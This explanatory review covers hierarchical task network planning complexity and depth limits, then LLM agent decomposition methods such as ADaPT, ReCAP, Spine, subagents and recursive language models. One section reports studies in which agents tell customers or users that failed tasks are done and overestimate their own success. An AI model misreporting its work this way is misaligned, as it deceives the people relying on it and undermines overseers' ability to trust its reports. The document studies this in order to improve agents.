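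The strata limit how many unfinished tasks the network can hold when the planner works forwards, removing each primitive task as it executes it. Starting from one task, with *h* strata and methods of at most *r* subtasks, the network holds at most *r*^*h* tasks at once, or 1 + *rh* if the problem is totally ordered. For *r* = 4 and *h* = 5, the limit is 1,024 tasks in the general case and 21 in the totally ordered case. This difference accounts for much of the gap between EXPSPACE and PSPACE in that row.

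Regular problems are no harder than classical planning, and Erol and colleagues show why with a version of the repetition example. They give *c* one method for each available action, of the form "do this action, then *c*", and one method for stopping. The planner can then produce any sequence of actions, just as a classical planner can, so the hierarchy adds nothing even though the trees may be very deep.

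### Where undecidability begins

The proof of undecidability uses two compound tasks side by side, each with methods that imitate a context-free grammar. One task's actions write letters and the other's erase them, and the preconditions force the two to take turns and to use the same letter each time. A plan therefore exists only if both grammars can produce the same string, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of context-free grammars. The problem is undecidable even though the set of states is finite. Classical planning with a finite set of states is decidable because a plan never needs to visit the same state twice, but an HTN plan may have to.

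More recent work has looked for exactly where the difficulty begins. In *Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks*, Zhang and Bercher studied problems with a single compound task that either disappears or splits into primitive tasks plus another copy of itself. This is close to the repetition of *p*. If the copy always comes last, the problem is PSPACE-complete. If the order is free, it is Ackermann-complete, which means it is decidable in principle, but its computational requirements grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

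The jump seems to come from the amount of unfinished work. When the copy comes last, the planner has to finish each round before starting another, but when the order is free, primitive tasks from any number of rounds can be pending at once. Dekker and Behnke, in *Barely Decidable Fragments of Planning*, had already identified a wider decidable class with the same complexity, which includes every problem where no network has more than one compound task.

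Tang and Bercher show that a small change can make a planning problem undecidable. The method for doors is of a type they call *linear*, which has at most one compound task, with any primitive tasks ordered before or after it. With linear methods, a problem that starts with one compound task is PSPACE-complete, but one that starts with two in no fixed order is undecidable. It is undecidable even if every non-empty method has just one primitive and one compound subtask, as long as the primitive one comes first in some methods and last in others. If the primitive subtask comes first in all of them, or last in all of them, the problem is PSPACE-complete however many compound tasks it starts with.

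Slightly relaxing the tail-recursion restriction also loses decidability. Tang and Bercher allow one primitive task after the recursive one, in the position that "close the door" has in the method for doors, and this makes the general problem undecidable even if it starts from a single compound task.

It may seem odd that one person's doors are only PSPACE-complete, given that there may be far more closings to remember than polynomial memory can hold. The algorithm avoids remembering them by working from both ends. After each split, it applies the "open" forwards from the initial state and undoes the "close" backwards from a guessed final state. It can then forget both actions, and at the end it only has to check that the two states are the same. Somebody who is actually walking through the building can't do this, because the closings are still to come. The memory for nesting is therefore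 a cost of carrying out the plan more than of finding out whether one exists. (Whether a few modules with such a memory could handle any depth is a separate question.)

Tang and Bercher also found that "regular" has had two meanings. As written, the original definition by Erol and colleagues requires only that the compound task have a definite place in the order, which would make the doors regular. Later papers require the compound task to come last, which excludes the doors. Both versions are PSPACE-complete for variable-free problems, which may be why nobody seems to have noticed the difference earlier. The table above uses the later meaning.

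### What a depth limit costs

A depth limit turns any set of methods into a non-recursive one. For the repetition of *p* with a limit of 3, a designer could replace *c* with three tasks, *c*3, *c*2 and *c*1, numbered by how many splits remain. Then *c*3 splits into "*p*, then *c*2" or *p*, *c*2 splits into "*p*, then *c*1" or *p*, and *c*1 can only become *p*. The same relabelling works for any HTN problem. It makes the existence of a plan decidable, but it also makes the set of plans finite, because non-recursive problems generate exactly the finite languages, as Höller and colleagues proved.

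A depth limit alone is a poor guide to how long or difficult a plan can be, because its practical effect also depends on the methods. Alford and colleagues describe a chain of tasks in which each splits into two copies of the next. After ten splits there are 1,024 copies of the last task, all at depth 10. With the methods for *c*, 1,024 repetitions of an action would need a tree of depth 1,024, and a limit of 10 would allow only ten.

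A generous depth limit can sometimes be harmless. A classical plan that never visits a state twice has fewer than 2^*F* steps, where *F* is the number of facts. Alford and colleagues use their doubling tasks to encode any variable-free classical problem as a non-recursive HTN problem, with a "skip" action to fill the unused steps. This encoding needs a depth only slightly greater than *F*.

Totally ordered problems also have a sufficient depth limit, but it can be very large. If a task appears twice on one branch, with the same state before it and the same state after it both times, the planner can replace the outer occurrence with the inner one. Every solvable problem therefore has a plan whose tree contains no such repeats, and the depth of that tree is at most the number of compound tasks times 4^*F*. For one compound task and ten facts, that is about a million. The replacement shortens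 the plan, so a limit of this size can exclude some plans, though every solvable problem remains solvable.

No formula can give a sufficient depth limit for HTN problems in general. If one could, a planner could calculate the limit, try the finitely many trees within it, and decide whether a plan exists, which Erol and colleagues proved impossible. The planner can still start with a low limit and raise it one split at a time. It will eventually find a plan if one exists, but otherwise it may never reach a depth at which it can safely stop.

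## Splitting a task only when the agent fails at it

An HTN planner splits a task because its designer listed that task as compound and wrote a method for it. An agent built on a large language model usually has no such list, so it needs another way to decide what to split. In *ADaPT*, Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023) proposed letting the agent attempt the whole task first and splitting it only if the attempt fails.

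ADaPT is short for "as-needed decomposition and planning for complex tasks", and it builds on two earlier designs. In ReAct, a language model picks an action, looks at the result and picks the next, keeping any plan in its running notes. In plan-and-execute designs, the model writes a complete plan first and then carries it out, so one step that is too hard can make the whole task fail.

### The procedure

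ADaPT has an executor, which works in the ReAct way, and a planner. Both are language models, and they can be the same model with different instructions. A short conventional program connects them. Given a task and its depth, the program does the following:

1. If the depth is over the limit, return "failed".
2. Otherwise, have the executor attempt the task within a fixed number of actions. The executor finishes by writing "task completed" or "task failed".
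3. If the executor wrote "task completed", return "succeeded".
4. If not, have the planner write a short plan, typically of three to five steps, joined by AND or OR.
5. Run this whole procedure on the steps, at a depth one greater. An AND plan succeeds if every step does, and an OR plan succeeds if any step does.

Prasad and colleagues count the whole task as depth 1, so a limit of 1 in their paper allows no splitting. The depths and limits below are one lower than theirs, to match the count used so far.

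Their main example is putting a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. Suppose the only mug is in a cabinet. The tree could then grow like this:

- Put a clean mug on the desk (depth 0; the executor fails, and the planner writes three steps joined by AND)
  - Find and take a mug (depth 1; the executor fails, and the planner writes three steps joined by OR)
    - Take a mug from the countertop (depth 2; fails)
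    - Take a mug from the cabinet (depth 2; succeeds)
    - Take a mug from the drawer (depth 2; never attempted)
  - Clean the mug in the sink (depth 1; succeeds)
  - Put the clean mug on the desk (depth 1; succeeds)

The designer of an HTN planner could have written the three hiding places as three methods for "find a mug". ADaPT needs no library of methods, but its planner's instructions for household tasks include six worked examples. One shows how to clean a mug and put it on a desk, and another shows how to search for a mug one place at a time. The model has to apply the same pattern to other objects and rooms.

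The planner can list the failed task itself as a step in its plan, so only the depth limit guarantees that the splitting ends. The limit also caps the number of times the executor runs. With five steps in every plan, that maximum is 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 for a limit of 2 and 156 for a limit of 3.

### What the experiments found

Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT in three text environments, with GPT-3.5 as both planner and executor. They used 134 tasks from ALFWorld, which simulates a household, and 100 from WebShop, which simulates an online shop with over a million products. In each WebShop task, the agent has to buy something that matches a customer's request. They built the third environment, TextCraft, themselves. Its 200 test tasks involve crafting Minecraft items, and some of the ingredients need crafting too.

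| Environment | Depth limit for ADaPT | ReAct | Plan-and-execute | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 2 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 71.6% |
| WebShop | 2 | 32.0% | 17.0% | 44.0% |
| TextCraft | 3 | 19.0% | 27.0% | 52.0% |

ADaPT gets more attempts than a single ReAct run, which could explain some of its lead. A fairer comparison is Reflexion, whose agent writes notes on a failed attempt and then restarts the whole task. Reflexion made a similar number of calls to the model and succeeded on 57.5%, 35% and 32% of tasks in the three environments. ADaPT's advantage probably comes from using the extra calls on the steps that failed. The researchers ran each model only once because of the cost. TextCraft's design suits their method, but ADaPT also did better in the two environments they didn't build.

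On a separate set of development tasks, success rose in all three environments when the depth limit went from 0 to 1, and again when it went from 1 to 2. Some steps of a first plan were evidently still too hard for GPT-3.5 to do directly.

TextCraft also makes it possible to vary the complexity of the task, because each item has a recipe tree of known depth. ADaPT succeeded on 78.2% of the items with recipes of depth 2, compared with 26.9% for ReAct, and on 38.7% of those with recipes of depth 3, compared with 1.8%. When ADaPT succeeded, the maximum depth of its task tree averaged 0.9 for recipes of depth 2 and 1.8 for recipes of depth 3, with a limit of 3 for both. Deeper recipes led to deeper task trees, but the task trees were shallower than the recipes because the executor could sometimes craft an ingredient and the item that needed it in one attempt.

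### Depth depends on the executor as well as the task

In ADaPT, a task is primitive if the particular executor completes it on that attempt without a plan. Prasad and colleagues show a TextCraft run in which the agent needs diorite, which it has to craft. The executor crafted it without further splitting. A weaker executor might have failed, and ADaPT would then have split "get diorite" into subtasks.

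The researchers varied the executor's ability, first by giving GPT-3.5 better or worse examples. The weakest version, which had examples only of basic skills such as taking or heating an object, succeeded on 3.3% of household tasks in the development set alone and on 41.7% with ADaPT. They then tried other models, including GPT-4 and the open model LLaMA-2, and ADaPT helped all of them. The tests didn't measure tree depth, but it follows from the procedure that a stronger executor gives shallower trees for the same tasks, because ADaPT never splits a task after the executor reports success.

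In *ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o with plain ReAct succeeded on 84% of ALFWorld tasks, while GPT-3.5 had managed only 71.6% even with ADaPT's help. The instructions differed, so the comparison is rough, but with GPT-4o as the executor most household tasks would probably have a tree of depth 0. The depth of a task such as putting a clean mug on a desk therefore depends on the executor. It can also vary with luck, because the same executor may find a mug in the first place it looks or give up after searching ten.

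### Can an agent tell that it has failed?

ADaPT never splits a task unless the executor admits failure. The importance of this condition is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose the executor succeeds on a fraction *p* of tasks and notices a fraction *r* of its failures, and splitting rescues a fraction *q* of the failures it notices. If it never mistakes a success for a failure, the overall success rate is

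*p* + (1 − *p*)*rq*.

With *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.6, an executor that notices every failure has a success rate of 76%. One that notices only half of its failures has a success rate of 58%, so it loses half the benefit of splitting.

Prasad and colleagues compared the agent's judgments of its own success with the actual results. In ALFWorld and TextCraft, the agent overestimated its success only slightly. A goal such as putting a mug on a desk is either met or not, and the environment's feedback usually makes this clear. In WebShop, where a product can match part of a request, the agent's estimate was more than 30 percentage points too high. The researchers acknowledge that when the agent wrongly judges that it has succeeded, ADaPT stops when it should split the task further.

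Newer models have the same weakness. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. When agents failed, they still told the customer that the job was done in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases. Older coding agents working with simulated personal apps falsely reported success in 75.8% of the failures in which they reported a status. An executor like that notices only about a quarter of its failures, and in the example above, ADaPT would raise its success rate from 40% to just 49%.

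Household tasks are not a safe exception either when actions can fail without an error message. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models in simulated rooms where a door might not respond or an object might move after the agent had put it in place. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and often failed to notice when something they had achieved was undone. Such an error would be especially harmful in an AND plan in ADaPT, because the agent would go on to try to clean a mug it had never picked up.

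Advani found that asking another language model to check the work is unreliable. None of the five models tested as judges scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones in the customer-service conversations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to judge a conversation successful when its closing message was confident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that predicted a 77% success rate for its finished work when the true rate was 22%. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs seems to work better than asking for a verdict. It tended to give the most accurate estimates, though they were still too optimistic.

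The most promising remedy is an objective check. In Advani's telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could see whether the fix had worked, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. This was the only such setting, so something else about it may have contributed to the low rate. Yang and colleagues also found that models stated somewhat higher confidence when they were right. A controller could therefore treat "task completed, 60% sure" as a reason to check before moving on.

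### Deciding before trying

An agent that splits a task before attempting it doesn't have to notice a failure first. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) ask the model either to list a problem's subproblems or to answer "This is a unit problem" and then solve it directly. They repeat the question for every subproblem, and the model finally merges the answers.

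The RDD method also lets one subproblem use the answer to another. For example, to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list, the model can write one subproblem that finds the lengths and another that reverses the answer to the first. The subproblems then no longer form a strict tree, because some links run between siblings. These links affect only the order in which the subproblems are solved, so they don't change the depth of the decomposition.

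Splitting first has its own risk, which the researchers express as a formula. Let *d* be the probability of a correct split, *m* the probability of a correct merge, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ the probabilities of solving the *n* subproblems. The chance of a correct final answer is then

*d* × *m* × *s*₁ × … × *s*ₙ.

No factor can exceed 1, so splitting can beat a direct attempt only if *d* × *m* is greater than the chance of solving the whole problem directly. Each subproblem must also be easier than the whole. With three subproblems and 95% for every factor, splitting succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the model should not split a problem it could solve directly 80% of the time.

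Llama 3 70B showed such a crossover when tested on joining one letter from each word in a list. With general examples in its instructions, the model did better without splitting on lists of 10 words, and better with RDD from 20 words upwards. On a second task, replacing each word with its length and reversing the list, the crossover came between five and seven words. The formula does not account for RDD encouraging the model to correct mistakes while merging. The model sometimes ignores a bad split and solves the original problem directly, so a failed subproblem does not always make the final answer wrong.

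Splitting a task beforehand can lower the success rate, as plan-and-execute did in WebShop, where it scored 17% to ReAct's 32%. If a failed attempt does no harm, splitting only after a failure can't lower the success rate, since *p* + (1 − *p*)*rq* is never less than *p*. An agent that searches an empty cabinet loses only time, but one that buys the wrong sofa may not be able to start again.

### Splitting until a step is an action

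Zhang and colleagues' ReCAP method also splits tasks in advance, but it revises the plan as it goes. The model writes a full list of subtasks and attempts only the first. If that subtask is an action the environment accepts, the agent performs it. Otherwise the model splits it again. After each subtask, successful or not, the program shows the model the rest of the parent task's plan again, and the model updates it based on the result.

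A primitive task here is again an item on a list, as in HTN planning, so a stronger executor does not turn "make a cheeseburger" into one action. On a cheeseburger recipe in a cooking simulator called Robotouille, the trees had an average depth of 3.4. Success fell from 80% with no depth limit to 60% with a maximum depth of 4 (in the researchers' own numbering), 10% with 3 and zero with 2. At the tighter limits, the model had to turn vague subtasks straight into actions.

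Zhang and colleagues also adapted ADaPT to Robotouille, using GPT-4o throughout:

| Robotouille tasks | ReAct | ADaPT | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action finishes at once | 38% | 40% | 70% |
| Some actions take time, such as cooking | 24% | 14% | 53% |

In the second row, ADaPT did worse than no splitting, which should not happen under the simple formula. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to separate contexts (a model's *context* is the text available to it when it answers). ADaPT gives each subtask a fresh context, so the executor working on the onions may have no record that lettuce is occupying the chopping board. ReCAP keeps a single context for the whole tree. Failed attempts may also have hurt ADaPT, because they use up steps and leave ingredients in the wrong places.

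ReCAP costs about three times as much as ReAct on ALFWorld, and it still relies on the model to judge whether larger subtasks are finished. It also needs a capable planner. In an earlier version of the work, Zhang, Chen and Xu found that every model with 14 billion parameters or fewer failed every Robotouille task, mostly because of poor high-level plans.

*HaReCAP*, a follow-up by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), reduces the model's work on the smallest steps. In successful ReCAP runs, between 24% and 46% of calls to the model only turned a subtask such as "pick up onion1 from board1" into the exact wording of a permitted action. Liu and colleagues collected these translations from past successes and turned the frequent ones into fixed rules. If a rule points to exactly one permitted action, the agent takes it without calling the model, and the step keeps its place in the tree. On tasks that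 both versions solved, this cut the text the model had to process and write by 15% to 20%.

### Subtasks that don't need their own agents

ADaPT runs its executor afresh for each subtask, and many newer systems start a separate subagent for each one, sometimes after training the model to delegate. *Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a new subtask doesn't require a new agent. The system is designed for coding agents, which write and test software.

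In Spine, an agent marks the start of a subtask with the command "Open" and its end with "Close" and a short result. "Next" closes one subtask and opens another beside it. The same agent works on all of these subtasks, but it can use a fourth command, "Spawn", to hand independent subtasks to other agents that can work in parallel. Opens and Closes have to match like brackets, so subtasks nest the way the doors do in the HTN example.

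Before each call to the model, Spine uses the markers to assemble a context with the full details of unfinished subtasks but only the results of finished ones. In one test, the agent was updating a large program and opened a subtask to change the program's parser, the part that reads commands. Inside that subtask, it opened another to check the new code. When the check passed, the agent closed the checking subtask with a brief result and went on with the parser. Closing the parser subtask later shrank the context from 65,815 tokens (words or parts of words) to 19,207.

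Spine doesn't wait for a failure before splitting, but "Close" depends on the agent's judgement that the subtask is finished. If that judgement is wrong, the parent task continues with a false result, and the details that might have revealed the mistake are no longer in the context. Coding agents have some protection because they can run a compiler or tests before closing a subtask.

Xiang and colleagues compared Spine with recursive subagents on SWE-Milestone, a set of 98 linked software updates, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

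| System | Score | Updates completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex unchanged | 38.1% | 14 | $681 |
| Recursive subagents | 42.4% | 17 | $1,750 |
| Spine | 42.6% | 19 | $461 |

The system with subagents scored almost as well as Spine but made nearly four times as many model calls, 32,650 compared with 8,792. Subagents made three quarters of those 32,650 calls. Much of the benefit of recursive subagents on these tasks therefore seems to come from dividing up the work and clearing away finished details, which a single agent can also do.

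Of the calls whose depth Spine recorded, 72.6% came from below depth 1 in the trees. When Xiang and colleagues set a depth limit of 1 on three of the projects, the scores fell from 36.4% to 28.6%, from 72.4% to 66.8% and from 33.7% to 27.4%, and the costs rose. Counting nested agents would miss this depth, because a single agent can open subtasks within subtasks without starting another agent.

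## Agents that hand subtasks to copies of themselves

Spine keeps its subtasks inside one agent, but many systems start a new agent, called a *subagent*, for each subtask. A subagent begins with little in its context and can work while its parent does something else. If subagents can start their own subagents, the agents form a tree. Its depth is easy to count because each split starts a separate agent.

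### One delegation, step by step

Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, documents delegation in detail. One use that Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* suggests is a reviewer that starts a verifier for each problem it finds. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to check a change to a payment system, and the reviewer finds four possible bugs:

- Check the change (depth 0, main conversation)
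  - Review the code (depth 1, reviewer)
    - Confirm or reject one possible bug (depth 2, one of four verifiers)

The delegation to the reviewer goes like this:

1. The parent writes a message describing the subtask.
2. Claude Code starts the reviewer with a fresh context. This contains the message, the reviewer's own instructions and usually the project's standing instructions, but not the earlier conversation or the files that the parent has read.
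3. The parent carries on or waits. Subagents of the main conversation normally run in the background, while a subagent that starts others normally waits for their reports.
4. The reviewer does the work and returns a final report. Its searches, test output and false starts stay in its own context.
5. The parent reads the report and uses it in its own work.

The main attraction of handing subtasks to copies is that the parent agent's context stays short. OpenAI's *Subagents*, an overview for users of the coding agent Codex, says that in a long context useful information gets buried under test logs and search results ("context pollution"), and that models become less reliable as the context grows ("context rot").

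The drawback is that the subagent has only the information the parent includes in its message. If the programmer said an hour ago that the old payment system must keep working, and the message leaves this out, the reviewer may approve a change that breaks it. ADaPT seems to have had the same problem in the cooking simulator. Claude Code also offers a *fork*, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, but a fork can't start further forks.

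A subagent's report may repeat unchecked text from a web page or file, so Claude Code labels the report as the subagent's words, which carry no authority from the user.

### What the parent starts

Systems differ in how much of an agent they give each subtask. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) starts from a single call to a model. Its method, RLM, is for texts too long for a model to read reliably in one go.

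An RLM stores the text as a variable in a programming environment. The root model receives only the text's length, a short extract and instructions for accessing the rest. It writes code, the environment runs it, and the model receives a shortened version of the printed output. The code can send pieces of the text to further model calls and store their answers in other variables. When the code sets a variable called "Final", its value becomes the answer.

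Suppose the text is a list of 5,000 questions, and the task is to count those about a place. The root model can write a loop that sends 50 questions at a time to a model call and adds up the 100 counts. It doesn't have to read the questions or write 100 separate requests. If each turn adds *c* tokens to a context that holds *K*, the root gets at most *K*/*c* turns, but each turn can launch any number of calls.

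The depth limit is usually 1, which means these calls go to an ordinary model with no programming environment. A higher limit allows a call to go to another RLM, which can write its own loops. The model that handles the calls can differ from the root model. The tests with GPT-5 at the root used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls below it.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses a whole agent as the unit of recursion. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and a way to run code. Each subagent gets a full harness, including web search, a planning step and a private workspace. The parent starts subagents with ordinary tool calls when there are up to five pieces of work. For more, it writes a script that starts them in parallel, potentially thousands at once. Subagents can write such scripts too, down to a default depth limit of 3.

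Lumer and colleagues tested this design on OOLONG, a benchmark of questions that require a model to classify the entries in a long text and combine the results. With GPT-5 throughout, the design scored 81.4% on 199 questions, compared with published scores of 71.8% for a single Codex-style agent and 64.4% for an RLM. The result favours giving subagents tools. It provides less evidence about depth, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the first split from that of any later ones. Many OOLONG questions need only one split, into entries or groups of entries.

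The two designs are also more alike than the terms "model call" and "whole agent" suggest. When the depth limit is greater than 1, an RLM's subordinate calls have their own programming environment and can delegate, so they are simple agents. Codex and Claude Code resemble the harness design because their subagents can read files and run commands.

### Nesting rules in coding agents

In June 2026, Codex had a default depth limit of 1, according to OpenAI's settings guide *Subagents*. The main agent could start subagents, but they couldn't start others. OpenAI advised users to keep this default unless they specifically needed recursive delegation, because a higher limit could turn a broad instruction into "repeated fan-out", which would use more tokens and computing and take longer. At that point Codex delegated only when the user asked. Later that month, a new "proactive" mode let it start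 subagents without being asked, still within the depth limit, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026).

Anthropic has changed its limit on nesting subagents in Claude Code several times. In June 2026, it first let subagents start subagents of their own, in chains up to five deep. In July, it turned nesting off by default and limited how many subagents could run at once, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026). By late November, nesting was on again, with a default limit of three layers below the main conversation.

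OpenClaw, another agent product, has a higher default, which OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives as 5.

| Product | Default depth limit | Default limit on agents running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | 6 open agent threads |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 subagents |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 subagents for each agent, plus overall limits |

Users can change all three depth limits, though OpenClaw allows nothing above 5.

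Companies want limits of this kind because the number of subagents can grow quickly with depth. If every agent started five subagents, a tree of depth 1 would contain five and a tree of depth 5 would contain 3,905. Limits on how many run at once slow this growth but don't necessarily stop it. Claude Code, for example, has no limit on the total number of subagents in a session.

A large tree of agents can still be shallow. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced "dynamic workflows", in which Claude writes a script that runs dozens or hundreds of subagents (Anthropic, 2026). All of them could be at depth 1. A low depth limit therefore restricts how many times work can be split again, but not how much work an agent can hand out.

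At the limit, Claude Code normally withholds the tool for starting subagents, so the agent there has to do the work itself. OpenClaw also calls an agent above the limit an "orchestrator" and one at the limit a "leaf". If the user changes the limit, existing sessions gain or lose the tools for delegating, so an agent can go from orchestrator to leaf while its task stays the same. Because the role depends on the agent's position in the tree, an observer can't infer from it whether the work is strategic or operational.

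### Whether a second split helps

The best-known evidence against deep trees is a small reproduction of the RLM experiments, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026). Wang tested two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, with no recursion and with depth limits of 1 and 2. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions from OOLONG and 20 from S-NIAH, a test of finding one phrase hidden in a long text.

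| Test and model | No recursion | Depth limit 1 | Depth limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| S-NIAH, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| S-NIAH, Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

On OOLONG, both models did worse with a limit of 2 than with a limit of 1. Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink". In one logged run, DeepSeek was asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, but it ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. In another run it spent 741 seconds on one question, repeatedly checking answers it already had.

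The OOLONG test used only 20 questions, too few to support much of a conclusion about depth. Each question is worth five percentage points, so Kimi K2's decline amounts to one question and DeepSeek's to fewer than two. For a model whose true accuracy is 40%, chance alone would typically move the score by about 11 points. Wang acknowledges the lack of significance testing but considers the effects large enough without it. That judgment is more reasonable for DeepSeek's fall from 100% to 70% on S-NIAH, a task that doesn't need splitting.

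DeepSeek's 0% without recursion is misleading too. The model had found the answers but gave them in long explanations, which the scoring rejected because they weren't in the required format. The jump to 42.1% therefore partly measures whether the model followed the format instructions. Wang found formatting failures in the recursive runs as well. These failures matter to anyone using the system, but they would be easier to fix than an inability to reason through several splits.

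DeepSeek's average time on S-NIAH rose from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 89.3 seconds with a recursion limit of 1 and 344.5 seconds with a limit of 2. Its token use fell from 25,200 to 20,100 per question when the limit rose from 1 to 2, so the deeper runs were slower but not more thorough.

The first version of the RLM paper, by Zhang and colleagues, compared only runs with and without model calls below the root. A May 2026 version added recursion depth limits of 2 and 3. Its four tests are questions about a codebase, research across 1,000 documents, OOLONG, and OOLONG-Pairs, a variant in which the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries.

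| Model | Test | Limit 0 | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Code | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | Document research | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Document research | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
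| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

For GPT-5, the first split gave most of the benefit on OOLONG, while scores on OOLONG-Pairs kept rising up to the highest depth limit tested. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, so the exact scores are uncertain, but they don't suggest that splitting stops helping beyond a depth of 1. The cost per question rose slightly, from $0.33 with a limit of 1 to $0.39 with a limit of 3.

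Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell by almost half at the second split. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poorer results at higher limits to errors in the code it writes. Subordinate calls with their own programming environment have more chances to make such errors, and a parent may then build on a failed result. This explanation seems plausible but must be incomplete, because the same model gained 23 points on document research when the limit rose from 1 to 2.

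### Training an agent to delegate

Except in some side experiments, the models in these tests had no special training as RLMs. They learned about delegation from their instructions, so the tests may not show how well delegation can work. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to delegate. Their method, RAO, uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

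One model acts as every agent in the tree, so it has to learn how to do a task, when to delegate part of it, how to describe that part and how to use the answer. An agent delegates by calling a function with a goal. It can call the function several times at once if the subtasks are independent, or wait for one answer before writing the next goal.

A simple way to reward a tree would be to give every agent the result of the whole task. But a subagent might do its job perfectly and still get no reward because its parent made a mistake. RAO gives each agent (each *node* of the tree) its own reward:

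*R* = *s* + λ × (average *s* of its immediate subagents)

Here *s* is the agent's success at its own task, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of a bonus for successful delegation. An agent with no subagents gets no bonus. With λ = 0.4, an agent that succeeds while two of its four subagents fail gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. An agent that fails even though all its subagents succeed gets 0.4.

The bonus depends on the proportion of subagents that succeed. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number instead, the model learned to launch many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate later collapsed. In two of their three main experiments they set λ to zero, since the model already delegated enough without the bonus.

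Training then compares each agent's reward with a baseline, which is the average reward at the root across the other attempts at the same whole task. With eight attempts, the baseline for every agent in one tree is the average of the root rewards from the other seven. Behaviour that earns more than the baseline becomes more likely.

There is one more adjustment, for depth. Trees usually have many more subagents than roots, so without it the model would learn mostly from the agents at the most crowded depths. If a batch contains *N* agents in total, *N*_*d* of them at depth *d*, and the greatest depth is *D*, each agent at depth *d* gets the weight

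*w*_*d* = *N* / ((*D* + 1) × *N*_*d*).

In a batch with 10 roots, 40 agents at depth 1 and 150 at depth 2, the weights per agent are about 6.7, 1.7 and 0.44, so each depth has the same total weight. In a crafting game, a model trained with depth weighting and separate rewards for subagents succeeded on 89% of tasks. The success rate was 75% without depth weighting, 79% when all subagents received the root's reward, and 61% with neither feature.

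### How deep the trained agents went

The crafting game, TextCraft-Synth, is a harder variant of the TextCraft environment that Prasad and colleagues built for ADaPT. It has invented items whose recipes can be arbitrarily deep. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model only on medium tasks, whose recipes have depth 4 to 6, and capped the tree of agents at depth 6. They then tested the model with a cap of 12 on tasks that included hard ones, whose recipes have depth 7 to 9.

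Two other experiments used less artificial material. OOLONG-Real consists of questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and DeepDive consists of questions that require a chain of web searches, each depending on an earlier answer. Both experiments used as a baseline a single agent that was trained with reinforcement learning on the same kind of task but couldn't delegate.

| Test | Depth limit in the test | Depth of successful trees | Recursive agent | Single agent |
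|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | 12 | up to 10 | 88% | 20% |
| OOLONG-Real | 2 | nearly always 1 | 0.320 (average score) | 0.203 (average score) |
| DeepDive | 4 | average 2.9 on tasks both agents solved, 4 on tasks only the recursive agent solved | 40% | 24% |

Extra attempts do not fully explain the large gap on hard crafting tasks. Even with 25 tries at each hard task, and credit if any of them worked, the single agent solved only 48%. It also had enough context for every task, since the test allowed 256,000 tokens. With a context of only 8,000 tokens, the single agent solved no hard tasks, while the recursive agent again solved 88%.

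The recursive agent also delegated to greater depths than it had in training. A subagent at depth 8 starts with a fresh context and a request to craft an item, just as one at depth 3 does. If the model can craft or delegate at one depth, it can do much the same at another.

Still, the set-up pushed the agent towards deep trees. Its instructions "highly recommended" delegating intermediate ingredients and encouraged subagents to delegate further. One of its tools showed the depth of each item's recipe. Each recursive agent had only 25 steps, whereas the single agent took an average of 60 on the medium tasks that both solved, so a recursive agent working alone would often have run out of steps. TextCraft-Synth is therefore good evidence that a trained agent can work through a tree of depth 10, but weaker evidence that the agent discovered for itself how deep the tree should be.

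OOLONG-Real is more informative about that, because the limit allowed a second split and successful agents almost never made one. They split the transcript once, gave each piece to a subagent and combined the answers. Each piece was then short enough to read, so there was little reason to split it again.

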